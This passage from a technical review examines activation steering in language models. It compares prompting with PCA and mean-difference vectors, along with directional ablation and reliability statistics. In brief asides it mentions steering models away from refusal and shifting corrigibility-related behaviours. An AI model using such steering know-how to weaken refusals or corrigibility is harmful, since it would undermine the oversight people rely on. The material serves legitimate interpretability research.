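| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
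| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting outperformed steering by a wide margin, especially on the larger model. Its average score was about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while steering with the mean difference averaged about 0.24 on both. Stronger steering also made the answers less relevant to the request, whichever method produced the vector.

The probe's results match the utility result on a far larger set of concepts. The probe detected these concepts almost exactly as well as the mean difference did, but scored less than half as high on steering. Detection was easy, though, since a classifier that counted words and had no access to the model's activations scored 0.914.

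Both PCA baselines score poorly, but neither uses the method behind the honesty vectors. One applies centred PCA to the positive examples alone, which removes much of what those examples share, including the concept. The other uses Zou and colleagues' formula for concepts, but randomly pairs activations from tokens throughout the texts instead of taking them from the last token of a template. The paired tokens may differ in grammar, subject and position as well as in the concept. AxBench therefore shows that PCA on poorly matched activations steers badly, but it doesn't test PCA on matched contrastive pairs.

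Imperfectly matched examples may also have hurt the mean difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones. Subtracting their averages gives a vector that can include the difference between the two models' writing styles as well as the concept. This may explain part of the gap between 0.239 and 0.894, but Wu and colleagues did not test it, and better examples alone might not close so wide a gap.

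### Can steering do better than a prompt?

Studies disagree on whether prompting is better. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and concluded that representation engineering tends to control behaviour more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning. But their definition of representation engineering includes methods that search for the vector with the best effect on the output, and methods that train adapters, as Zou and colleagues did for power. A good average across all these methods is little evidence of how well a fixed vector from PCA works. Wehner and colleagues also conclude that the field needs benchmarks that allow thorough comparisons, which AxBench was meant to provide.

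The choice of direction can matter as much as the choice of method. In AxBench, features from sparse autoencoders did worse than the mean difference. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe their work as a partial rebuttal. When they used labelled examples to select the features and describe what each one did, steering scored almost as well as fine-tuning with LoRA. A low score can therefore come from choosing the wrong feature for a concept, although prompting, which had scored well above LoRA, still comes out ahead.

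*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) examines why prompts work better. A prompt also changes activations, so its effect can be treated as a kind of steering and compared with that of a fixed vector. The paper finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce what a prompt does. One important difference is that a fixed coefficient steers every token equally strongly, whereas the strength of a prompt's effect varies from token to token. The paper's alternative keeps a single direction but estimates a separate coefficient for each token from its activation. This did better than existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering towards personas. Prompting was still stronger on IFEval, which tests following more complex instructions, and the paper attributes this to the limits of a single direction.

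That finding complicates Vogel's case for adjustable strength. She could set her coefficient to any value, but she then had to apply the same value to every token, including those where a prompt might have had no effect.

The most recent comparison, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), tested a new method with three models on AxBench, TruthfulQA, emotion and the "Big Five" personality traits. The method replaces the mean difference with a subspace, which can contain more than one direction. On AxBench, it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the mean difference but lower than prompting. On the other three tasks, it beat prompting with every model.

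This pattern makes sense because a model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but an instruction to be truthful doesn't identify which familiar belief is false. Zou and colleagues saw the same result on TruthfulQA when they told LLaMA-2 to be truthful. Still, the method that beat prompting was tuned, and even its simplified settings did better than the mean difference in most cases, so its success can't be credited to the simpler vectors it was designed to replace.

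Work on personality has also moved away from PCA. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their method takes a plain-language description of a trait and automatically collects activations that show the trait and activations that don't. The vector is the difference between the means of the two groups. Subtracting it suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted one, and measuring activations along it can help monitor the trait. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them by arithmetic. Because these methods use mean differences, their results are not evidence about the first principal component.

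### Arithmetic with a reasoning vector

Højer and colleagues used PCA on contrasting activations and measured accuracy, which doesn't require judging the output's tone. In one question, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. Without steering, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model added 2 and 1/2 and answered 2.5. With a steering coefficient of −2.6, it worked out that half of two bolts is one bolt and correctly answered 3. The steered text was a coherent calculation, so in this case the vector did more than make certain words more likely.

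The overall gain is harder to judge. Højer and colleagues tried many coefficients between −3 and 3, and their curve is so jagged that its highest point is probably partly luck. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the strength on one set of requests and measuring the score on another, but Højer and colleagues don't describe doing this for the coefficient. They also don't report a random-vector control.

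The researchers also measured how the vector changed the model's probabilities. They expected a vector that improved reasoning to make the model more certain and concentrate its probability on the right answer. In Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, uncertainty fell slightly as accuracy rose on a test of completing sentences with the right name, but the right answer's probability changed very little on average. In the Mistral model, accuracy on simple deductions improved while uncertainty rose slightly. A vector can evidently raise a test score without having the effect its name suggests.

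### Exchanging the sentiment of two reviews

An experimenter who adds a vector to a model's activations has to decide how large a change is reasonable. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, avoided this decision with a method called directional patching. They ran a positive and a negative text of the same length through the model, then replaced the part of one text's activations that lay along a direction with the corresponding part from the other text, leaving the rest unchanged. The size of the change therefore comes from the model's own activations on the two texts, and the experimenter has no coefficient to choose.

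The directions came from simple film reviews that all followed one template, so almost nothing varied except the positive or negative wording. These conditions are ideal for PCA. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the first principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean difference. The table shows how often patching reversed the judgement of another model, Pythia-1.4B, at the best layer for each method.

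| Direction | Template reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The principal component reversed the model's answer on about one in eight real reviews, roughly 20 times as many as a random direction. This is better evidence than a few striking outputs because it comes from many real sentences and has a proper control. The result also shows that the effect can be much smaller outside the template. On real reviews, PCA did worse than every other method except the random direction, and a direction trained to change the answer did more than four times as well.

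Logistic regression did about as well as the mean difference here, although it had hardly steered at all in the utility experiment. The two probably performed similarly here because the examples were so clean that both methods found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 in GPT-2 small. A classifier's direction can be useful for steering, but it is more likely to differ from the mean difference when the data contain other patterns that help with classification.

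### Removing a direction

To remove a direction v from an activation h, an experimenter computes

h − (h · v / |v|²) v

where |v| is the length of v. Tigges and colleagues did this at every token and every layer of Pythia-2.8B, then asked the model to classify real film reviews. They had kept only reviews that it classified correctly, so it started at 100%. Without the sentiment direction, accuracy fell to 62%. If guessing gives 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points that separated it from chance. Removing random directions changed the result by less than one point.

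Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although a comma has no sentiment. The model apparently stored a summary of the preceding words at the commas. An experimenter who removed the direction only at words like "terrible" would have missed this effect and might have concluded that the model hardly relied on the direction.

Because this result comes from removing a direction, it supports the representation claim more directly than any amount of steering. But the direction was trained on labelled examples to have the greatest effect on the output, and Tigges and colleagues warn that such training can overfit its examples and push activations into unusual states. The experiment shows that Pythia depends on some direction related to sentiment, but not that removing the first principal component, which had a much weaker effect in the patching test, would harm the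 model's performance equally.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar result in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Removing a valence axis, a direction that runs from negative to positive emotion, at one late layer lowered the accuracy of a sentiment readout by 37.2 percentage points. Across the three language models tested, removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points. The paper describes the result as evidence about a direction in the activations, not about the circuit that uses it.

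In both studies, the random control is weaker than it looks. *Nine Emotion Centroids* gives its random directions the same length as the valence axis, but this doesn't make the two removals equally large, because the length of v cancels out in the formula above. The size of a removal depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. In Pythia-2.8B, whose activations have 2,560 entries, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/2,560 of an activation's squared length. Removing it leaves the activation almost unchanged, so it is unsurprising that the model behaves as before. A harder test would remove a direction that accounts for as much of the activation as the sentiment direction does but represents something else, such as sentence length.

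Sentiment is also an easy case, because much ordinary text depends on it. Other researchers have extended the evidence somewhat, reporting that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction. Zou and colleagues' control experiments on honesty and power added vectors or trained adapters, but included no comparable test of what the model loses when the direction is removed.

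## Tests of reliability across inputs, behaviours and models

Most of the results so far are either averages over many inputs or hand-picked single outputs. Someone who adds an honesty vector to a chat model also needs to know how often the vector will make an answer less honest, which an average can't show.

### How an average can hide failures

In a hypothetical example, ten questions each have an honest answer and a dishonest one. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer before converting the scores into probabilities. The experimenter subtracts the dishonest answer's logit from the honest one's, with and without steering. One steering vector raises this difference by 1 on all ten questions. Another raises it by 3 on five questions and lowers it by 1 on the other five. Both vectors raise the difference by 1 on average, but the second makes the model less honest on half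 the questions.

Reliability studies therefore use two measures. For a single input, let

m = logit of the target answer − logit of the opposite answer

The steering effect size is m with steering minus m without it. An effect size of 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer over the opposite one by about 2.7, and an effect size of 3 by about 20. The second measure is the fraction of inputs with a negative effect size, meaning those steered in the wrong direction.

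A vector with random effects would push about half of the inputs the wrong way, so a share of 50% is no better than chance. A tiny fall in m also counts the same as a huge one, and a fall in m doesn't always change the answer. If m drops from 4 to 3, the target answer is still more likely, but by a smaller margin.

### Variation between inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets concern a model's personality, opinions or attitudes, such as willingness to accept changes to its goals. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with the mean difference between activations for the two answers. They tried seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the resulting values of m, and called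 its slope the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

Every behaviour had some inputs with a negative slope, and in several sets they made up almost half of the total. Most slopes for corrigibility clustered around one positive value, though with a wide spread, while those for a preference for immediate rewards formed two separate clusters. In some sets with two clusters, one cluster was below zero.

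The position of the answers explains some of this. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was option B, while a self-awareness vector worked better when the target was option A. Suppose that the second vector in the invented example contributes 1 towards honesty and 2 towards option B. If B is the honest answer, the contributions add up to 3. If A is the honest answer, they add up to −1, so the vector pushes towards the dishonest answer. Tan and colleagues had placed the target answer equally often under each letter, but this did not prevent the problem. The letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large part of the variation in some sets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

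Steering barely changed some behaviours. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too few or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that it may represent what people call one behaviour as several. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Changed prompts

They also computed vectors under one prompt and used them under another. Some of the new prompts told the model to show more of the behaviour and others less. In some tests, the user's instruction contradicted the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a chat model. To judge how well a vector carried over, they divided its steerability under the new prompt by that of a vector computed under the new prompt. A ratio of 1 would mean that the old vector worked just as well.

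Behaviours that responded well under the original prompt usually responded well under the new ones too. But the effect was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen, and for several behaviours a reasonable change of prompt made the vector fail. This qualifies Vogel's argument that a user would find a vector harder to override than a prompt, because what the user writes can still change how well the vector works, even though the user can't remove it.

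Vectors carried over better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. Tan and colleagues point out that this limits the vectors' usefulness, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

### Agreement between the difference vectors

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of these failures in the activations used to make the vectors. The experiments covered 36 of the same behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each one, Braun computed the mean difference from 250 pairs at layer 13 and tested it with a coefficient of 1 on 500 other questions.

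Steering moved about a third of all inputs in the wrong direction, with shares for individual behaviours ranging from 3% to 50%. The overall result changed little across seven ways of writing the training prompts. For the six behaviours that responded best, 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs still moved in the wrong direction, depending on the training prompts. For the six that responded worst, around half did.

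One predictor of success was how far the difference vectors for individual pairs agreed with their mean. Braun measured this with the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs steered in the wrong direction. Braun reports that both rank correlations were statistically significant. (A rank correlation, usually written ρ, is 1 when two measures put the behaviours in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

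The vectors' lengths give an idea of how much agreement there was. Suppose every difference d has the same length L, and m now stands for their mean. The cosine between d and m is (d · m)/(L|m|), and the average of d · m is |m|², so

average cosine = |m|/L

For the behaviours that responded best to steering, a typical difference was about twice as long as the mean difference. For those that responded worst, it was more than four times as long, because differences in conflicting directions largely cancelled in the mean. The lengths varied fairly little within each set, so the formula should be roughly right. It gives an average cosine of about 0.5 for the best behaviours and less than 0.25 for the worst, or angles of about 60 degrees and more than 75 degrees. Even where steering worked well, the vector matched the direction of the difference for any single pair only roughly.

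### Separation along the vector

Braun's other predictor was how well the vector separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Each activation is projected onto the line through the two groups' means, and the separation is

d′ = distance between the two means / typical spread within a group

The typical spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. If the means are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1. In that case, if both distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen target activation lies further along the line than a randomly chosen opposite one about 76% of the time.

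Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer inputs steered in the wrong direction, and Braun again found that the rank correlations were statistically significant. A natural explanation is that adding a fixed vector can move most activations from one tight cluster to another, but not when the clusters overlap.

Braun also projected the activations onto two directions trained to separate the groups, one from logistic regression and the other from linear discriminant analysis, which takes the shape of the clusters into account. These directions separated the groups even for some behaviours that responded poorly to steering. This is unsurprising, because Braun found and tested the directions on the same 1,000 activations. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with so many dimensions a classifier can nearly always find a direction that separates 1,000 points. Separation along the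 steering vector is more informative, because that vector is the mean difference between the groups and isn't optimised to separate them.

Both of Braun's findings are correlations across behaviours in one 2023 model, and Braun acknowledges that they don't prove causation. A coherent linear representation might produce both the agreement and the successful steering. Agreement also may not be enough for reliable steering, because training prompts that included an instruction made the differences agree more closely but did not make steering more reliable.

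### Whether the results carry over to principal components

Both studies used only mean-difference vectors. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues expect the results to apply to other methods that add a fixed vector, but they did not test this. Extending the results to principal components requires a mathematical argument.

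Uncentred PCA chooses the direction along which the differences have the largest average squared component. The shared shift m contributes |m|² to this average along its own direction. If all the differences have length 1, their total average square is 1. Braun's ratio of 2 for the best behaviours implies |m| is about 1/2, so the shared shift accounts for about a quarter of the total. The ratio of more than 4 for the worst behaviours implies a share of less than one-sixteenth.

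When the shift accounts for a quarter of the total, few unrelated patterns are likely to be larger, so PCA should find nearly the same direction as the mean difference and succeed and fail in much the same cases. When the shift accounts for only a sixteenth, an unrelated pattern such as the answer letter can become the first component with just over 6% of the total, provided that the differences vary little along m. PCA should therefore be no more reliable than the mean difference where steering is easy, and it may be considerably worse where steering is hard. Im and Li's comparison fits this, since PCA did worse on all seven of their behaviours, but the vectors they compared also differed in length and possibly in centring.

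High agreement between pairs does little to help centred PCA when the order of subtraction is fixed, because centring removes the mean difference, m. Agreement is probably high for persona prompts like Vogel's, because every pair contains the same two instructions, but it could come from the wording of those instructions as much as from honesty.

No change of estimator can help when two inputs need pushes in opposite directions.

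### Predicting success from the model's own output step

Braun's predictors use the training pairs. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead uses the logit lens, which takes the step that converts a model's final activation into scores for every token and applies it to the activations of an earlier layer. Billa defines linear accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct answer the highest score.

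For the main test, Billa wrote families of prompts that each have two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid". The steering vector is the mean activation for prompts with the target answer minus the mean activation for prompts with the other answer. Billa added this vector to the activations for prompts with the other answer and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose.

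The table shows the rank correlation between a family's highest accessibility at any layer and the largest steering effect. The last column leaves out families with an accessibility of 0.1 or less.

| Model | Correlation across 23 or 24 families | Accessibility above 0.1 only (number of families) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10) |
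| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14) |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because they include families for which both numbers are close to zero. Without those families, the correlation is still high in three models but drops to about 0.5 in the other two, where it could be due to chance. The measure therefore seems better at identifying hopeless cases than at ranking the rest.

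Steering produced little or no gain in many cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest gain was about 20 percentage points, for Europe and Asia, and 17 of the 24 families gained less than 4 points. Sentiment, with the answers "positive" and "negative", gained about 2 percentage points.

Accessibility also helps identify the best layer for steering. Billa tested this with broader topics, comparing accessibility with the steering effect across each model's layers.

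| Topic | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Geography | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Sequences (days, months, letters) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The correlations are positive in all four architectures, but they are inflated because accessibility and steering effects both increase with depth. Across five topics in Gemma-2-2B, the overall rank correlation was 0.78, and the ordinary correlation after accounting for depth was 0.51.

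Billa tried to steer Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris by adding a vector at different layers. Adding it at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

The comparison between concepts worked only with carefully standardised prompts. The prompts for Billa's broader topics differed in format and number of possible answers, and across those topics the correlation between accessibility and steering was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Someone ranking an arbitrary collection of concepts could therefore get misleading results.

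### Concepts that are present but not linearly available

Billa compared the logit lens with a small neural network trained to correct the activation before the output step. For geography in Gemma-2-2B, the lens got at most 28% of answers right, while the network got 100%. For sequences, the network passed 50% at layer 1, while the lens did not pass 10% until layer 19. Billa concludes that a concept can be in one of three states. If the model has not yet represented the concept, no steering method can work. If the model has represented it in a nonlinear form, adding a mean difference fails, but another method might work. If the representation is aligned with the model's output step, adding a mean difference works.

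This explains how a model can contain the information a task requires and still not respond to a vector. The evidence for a *nonlinear* form is weaker, because the network might have learned to answer the questions itself. If a prompt ends "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the network needs only the last day to predict "Thursday", so success at layer 1 doesn't show that the model had already computed the answer.

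The logit lens also tests only one linear way of reading an activation. When Billa used the tuned lens, which adds a trained linear correction, the geography score at layer 22 rose from 26% to 70%. Much of the information that seemed to be missing was therefore linearly available, but not in the form the output step uses. In this study, "not linearly available" means only that the output step cannot yet use the information, so the model may still have a linear direction for the concept.

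Billa explains why steering works by noting that the model's output step is roughly linear, so the output for a steered activation is approximately the output for the original activation plus the output for the vector alone. On this account, steering succeeds if the vector alone gives the target word a high score. In Gemma-2-2B, the target for the Europe and Asia vector ranked third among about 256,000 tokens. The target for the odd and even numbers vector ranked below 13,000th, and that vector hardly steered the model even though the concept's accessibility was moderate.

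Vogel asked whether her vectors changed the model's intentions or only made related words more likely. For Billa's one-word answers, making related words more likely seems to account for much of the effect, especially in late layers. It isn't clear how to apply the measure to honesty, which has no single answer word. For refusal, which is also a behaviour rather than a word, Billa instead used the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Steering Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct away from refusal worked from the middle layer onwards, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' use of middle layers for behaviours.

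### The cost of a stronger push

Raising the coefficient to strengthen a weak steering effect also pushes harder on inputs that the vector moves in the wrong direction, and it disturbs text unrelated to the concept.

At moderate steering strengths, the loss of general ability can be small. Braun cites tests by Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced the mean-difference method that Braun and Tan used. In those tests, steering with coefficients of 1 and −1 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, by a couple of percentage points. At large coefficients, both GPT-4 and human readers rated the model's open-ended text lower in quality.

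Fluency can break down quite suddenly. In Billa's refusal test, the text was coherent with a coefficient of 0.5 but collapsed into repetition at 2 and above. Vogel's Mistral model collapsed similarly when steered most strongly towards honesty. One explanation Braun discusses is that strong steering creates activations unlike any that the later layers processed in training.

Billa measured how much steering changed Gemma-2-2B's behaviour on 50 prompts unrelated to the concept by calculating the KL divergence between the model's probabilities with and without steering. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. In natural-logarithm units, a value of 0.06 corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 67–33 in a choice between two words.

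| Answers | Rise in target's probability | KL divergence on unrelated prompts | Rise divided by divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 |
| Metal / wood | 0.167 | 0.062 | 2.7 |
| Mammal / bird | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 |
| Singular / plural | 0.050 | 0.011 | 4.6 |
| Even / odd | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 |

The mammal and bird vector achieved two-thirds of the effect of the Europe and Asia vector with about a sixth of the side effects, so useful vectors can differ in how much they disturb everything else. Billa recommends the ratio in the last column as a measure of efficiency, but it can't be used alone, because the odd and even number vector has almost the same ratio as the Europe and Asia vector despite doing almost nothing.

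Longer vectors had larger side effects, almost regardless of the concept. Across 27 families, the rank correlation between vector length and KL divergence was 0.96. Adding random vectors of the same lengths would show how much of the side effects comes from length alone.

KL divergence can detect a change in a model's output but doesn't show whether the change matters. Using a different synonym and giving a wrong medical dose could produce similar values. A test such as MMLU can miss some changes, because a model can keep its score while its tone or opinions change.

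### Larger and newer models

Different models tend to find the same concepts easy or hard to steer. Tan and colleagues found this for behaviours in Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, and concluded that steerability depends more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model. Billa found the same pattern for one-word answers in models released after Llama 2. Accessibility in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B with a rank correlation of 0.88, nearly as well as Llama's own accessibility did. The problem therefore extends beyond Llama 2, though similar training data could give different models similar weaknesses.

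The evidence on model size is mixed. Billa tested five sizes of Pythia, a series of research models with the same design and training data, on 23 of the one-word families.

| Parameters | Average accessibility | Average rise in target's probability | Families with accessibility above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 0.011 | 5 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 0.038 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.022 | 7 |
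| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 0.030 | 9 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 0.037 | 9 |

Billa describes the average effect as growing about 3.4 times from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410-million-parameter model already had a slightly larger effect than the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Accessibility, by contrast, rises steadily with size before levelling off, so larger models may make more concepts available to the output step without becoming easier to steer. The gain for Europe and Asia was 77 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, but those models differ in more than size.

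Less is known about the effect of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Tan and Braun used only chat models, whereas Billa used mostly base models, which haven't had this training. Steering failed for many concepts in both kinds of model, so neither having nor lacking chat training is enough to make steering reliable. A direct test would compare a base model with its chat version on the same prompts. Billa lists such a comparison for Llama-3.2-1B but reports no result.

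Billa cites a 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, and showed that these directions affected its behaviour. Steering can evidently work in a far more capable model than Llama 2, but this result does not establish whether it fails on fewer inputs in such a model. The largest model for which Tan, Braun or Billa measured reliability had 14 billion parameters.

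## Tests of whether a concept is one direction

A steering vector that pushes a third of inputs the wrong way may be a poor estimate of a good direction, or no single good direction may exist. The distinction matters for the linear representation hypothesis, but researchers use that name for claims of very different strength.

### Stronger and weaker forms of the hypothesis

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. These two versions differ in how many features they claim are linear, but the claim that a single concept, such as honesty, is linear can also be stronger or weaker.

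| Claim | What it means for honesty | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one direction tracks or changes honesty in some contexts | No direction does better than chance |
| Uniqueness | All the directions that work are the same, apart from length and estimation error | Very different directions work equally well |
| Universality | The same direction works for excuses, court testimony and tax forms | The direction changes with the context |
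| Use | Later layers rely on this direction in the model's ordinary work | Removing it makes no difference, or adding it works by some other route |

Vogel's demonstrations support only the existence claim. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, but finds plenty of evidence that some features are roughly linear over a useful range. Lee and colleagues also point out that new models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied. This makes it harder to accumulate evidence than in physics, where the universe stays the same, because a direction found in LLaMA-2 may have no counterpart in its successors.

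### How reading and steering directions are related

Park and colleagues worked out mathematically when a concept has one direction for reading and one for steering. Their account concerns the model's last step, which compares the final activation λ with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. The logit of a word is the dot product λ · γ, so the logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king" is

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

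If the differences for queen and king, woman and man, and all similar pairs lie along one direction r, then the dot product λ · r measures how far the model favours the female word in any of these pairs, so r is the reading direction.

Adding a steering vector s to λ favours the female word if s · r is positive. To leave other concepts unchanged, s must also be at right angles to the reading direction of every concept that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French.

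In a two-dimensional example, let the reading direction be (1, 0) for sex and (1, 1) for language. Adding (1, 0) raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the reading for sex by 1 and leaves the reading for language unchanged, because 1 − 1 = 0. The steering vector that changes only the reading for sex is 45 degrees away from the reading direction for sex. Unlike the reading direction, which depends only on the concept's own word pairs, the steering direction also depends on the other concepts.

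The angle of 45 degrees has no deep meaning, however, because training doesn't determine the angles. Park and colleagues show that transforming all the word vectors with an invertible matrix, and applying a matching transformation to the activations, changes the angles but leaves the probabilities exactly the same. They therefore choose a measure of angles that puts independent concepts at right angles, which they call the causal inner product. With this measure, the reading and steering directions coincide. The requirement still leaves as many free choices as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues adopt the simplest option.

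Their tests on LLaMA-2 covered 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as verb endings, but others included country and capital, or French and Spanish. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the directions from one word to the other were more alike across the concept's word pairs than across random pairs. In one steering example, the most probable continuation of "Long live the" changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the five most probable words. In a related test, steering towards the female word didn't affect the choice between "king" and "King".

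This is good evidence of clean control over single words. It can't easily be extended to honesty, because there is no list of word pairs that differ only in honesty.

Steering one concept without changing others also requires enough dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model represents three independent concepts in two dimensions. To change only one concept, a steering vector would have to be at right angles to the reading directions of the other two. In a plane, only the zero vector is at right angles to two different directions, so steering one concept always changes at least one of the others. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but it may represent even more concepts.

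Right angles alone are weak evidence of meaningful structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the right angles in Park and colleagues' work appear "practically everywhere", even where they should not. This is unsurprising, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees. This objection applies to the geometry but does not affect the result with "king" and "queen".

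### Why successful steering does not single out a direction

*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, uses steering to check whether a model uses the directions that a probe finds. According to the paper, concluding that a model uses a direction requires showing that the direction affects the output. This condition is necessary, but many directions can meet it at once.

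For a small push, the effect on an output is approximately the dot product of the added vector and the output's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation. Let the output be the logit of an honest answer minus the logit of a dishonest one, and let its gradient be g = (2, 1, 0). Then

- (1, 0, 0) has the effect 2 × 1 = 2
- (0, 2, 0) has the effect 1 × 2 = 2

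The two vectors are at right angles but have the same effect. The vector (1, 0, 50) has that effect too, because the output ignores the third entry. So does every other vector (a, b, c) with 2a + b = 2, and together these vectors form a plane. An experimenter who finds one of them and sees the answer become more honest can't tell from that result which of them, if any, the model uses.

The approximation becomes inaccurate for large pushes because the gradient changes as the activation moves. Suppose the output also contains the term −b²/2. At full strength, (1, 0, 0) still has an effect of 2, but (0, 2, 0) now has an effect of 2 − 2 = 0. At a tenth of the strength, the effects are 0.2 and 0.18, so the difference would be easy to miss. Steering often uses strong pushes, so two vectors with similar effects at low strength may produce quite different text at the strength an experimenter chooses.

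A different prompt can also separate the vectors. If the gradient for that prompt is (2, 0, 1), the vectors' effects are 2 and 0. Measuring more outputs also helps, since a spelling test would detect a vector that made the model honest but changed its spelling. Park and colleagues get a unique steering direction by requiring it to leave many other concepts unchanged, a requirement that is missing when a demonstration scores only honesty.

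### A test of non-uniqueness in real models

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalize this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They replace g with a matrix J of the gradients of all the logits. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, adding n to a steering vector v doesn't change the logits, since J(v + n) = Jv. Testing more prompts doesn't help distinguish v from v + n if n has no effect on the output for any of them. The proof holds only for the linear approximation, and only if such an n exists.

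Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits, including truthfulness and politeness. They steered each model with a mean difference, then added a random vector at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the text for the trait. The two sets of scores differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both under the 0.2 threshold they used for a negligible difference.

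The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the steering vector, because the random vector added to it had a length of only 1. If the steering vector was 10 units long, the addition turned it by less than 6 degrees, and so small a turn would be unlikely to matter.

In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the addition as long as the steering vector and measured how far the logits for the next token moved. The addition moved them 85% to 105% as far as steering had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. Outputs that change this much are not equivalent. They stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one caused an even larger change. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are about 1.4 times as far apart as either is long, so geometry alone would make the addition's effect about 0.71 times the replacement's. In Qwen, it was 0.67 to 0.73 times the replacement's.

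The cosines between the mean difference and the first principal component ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores the two vectors produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were 123 degrees apart and the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. Vectors pointing in such different directions would probably have had noticeably different effects if both had steered strongly, so one or both may have done very little at this strength.

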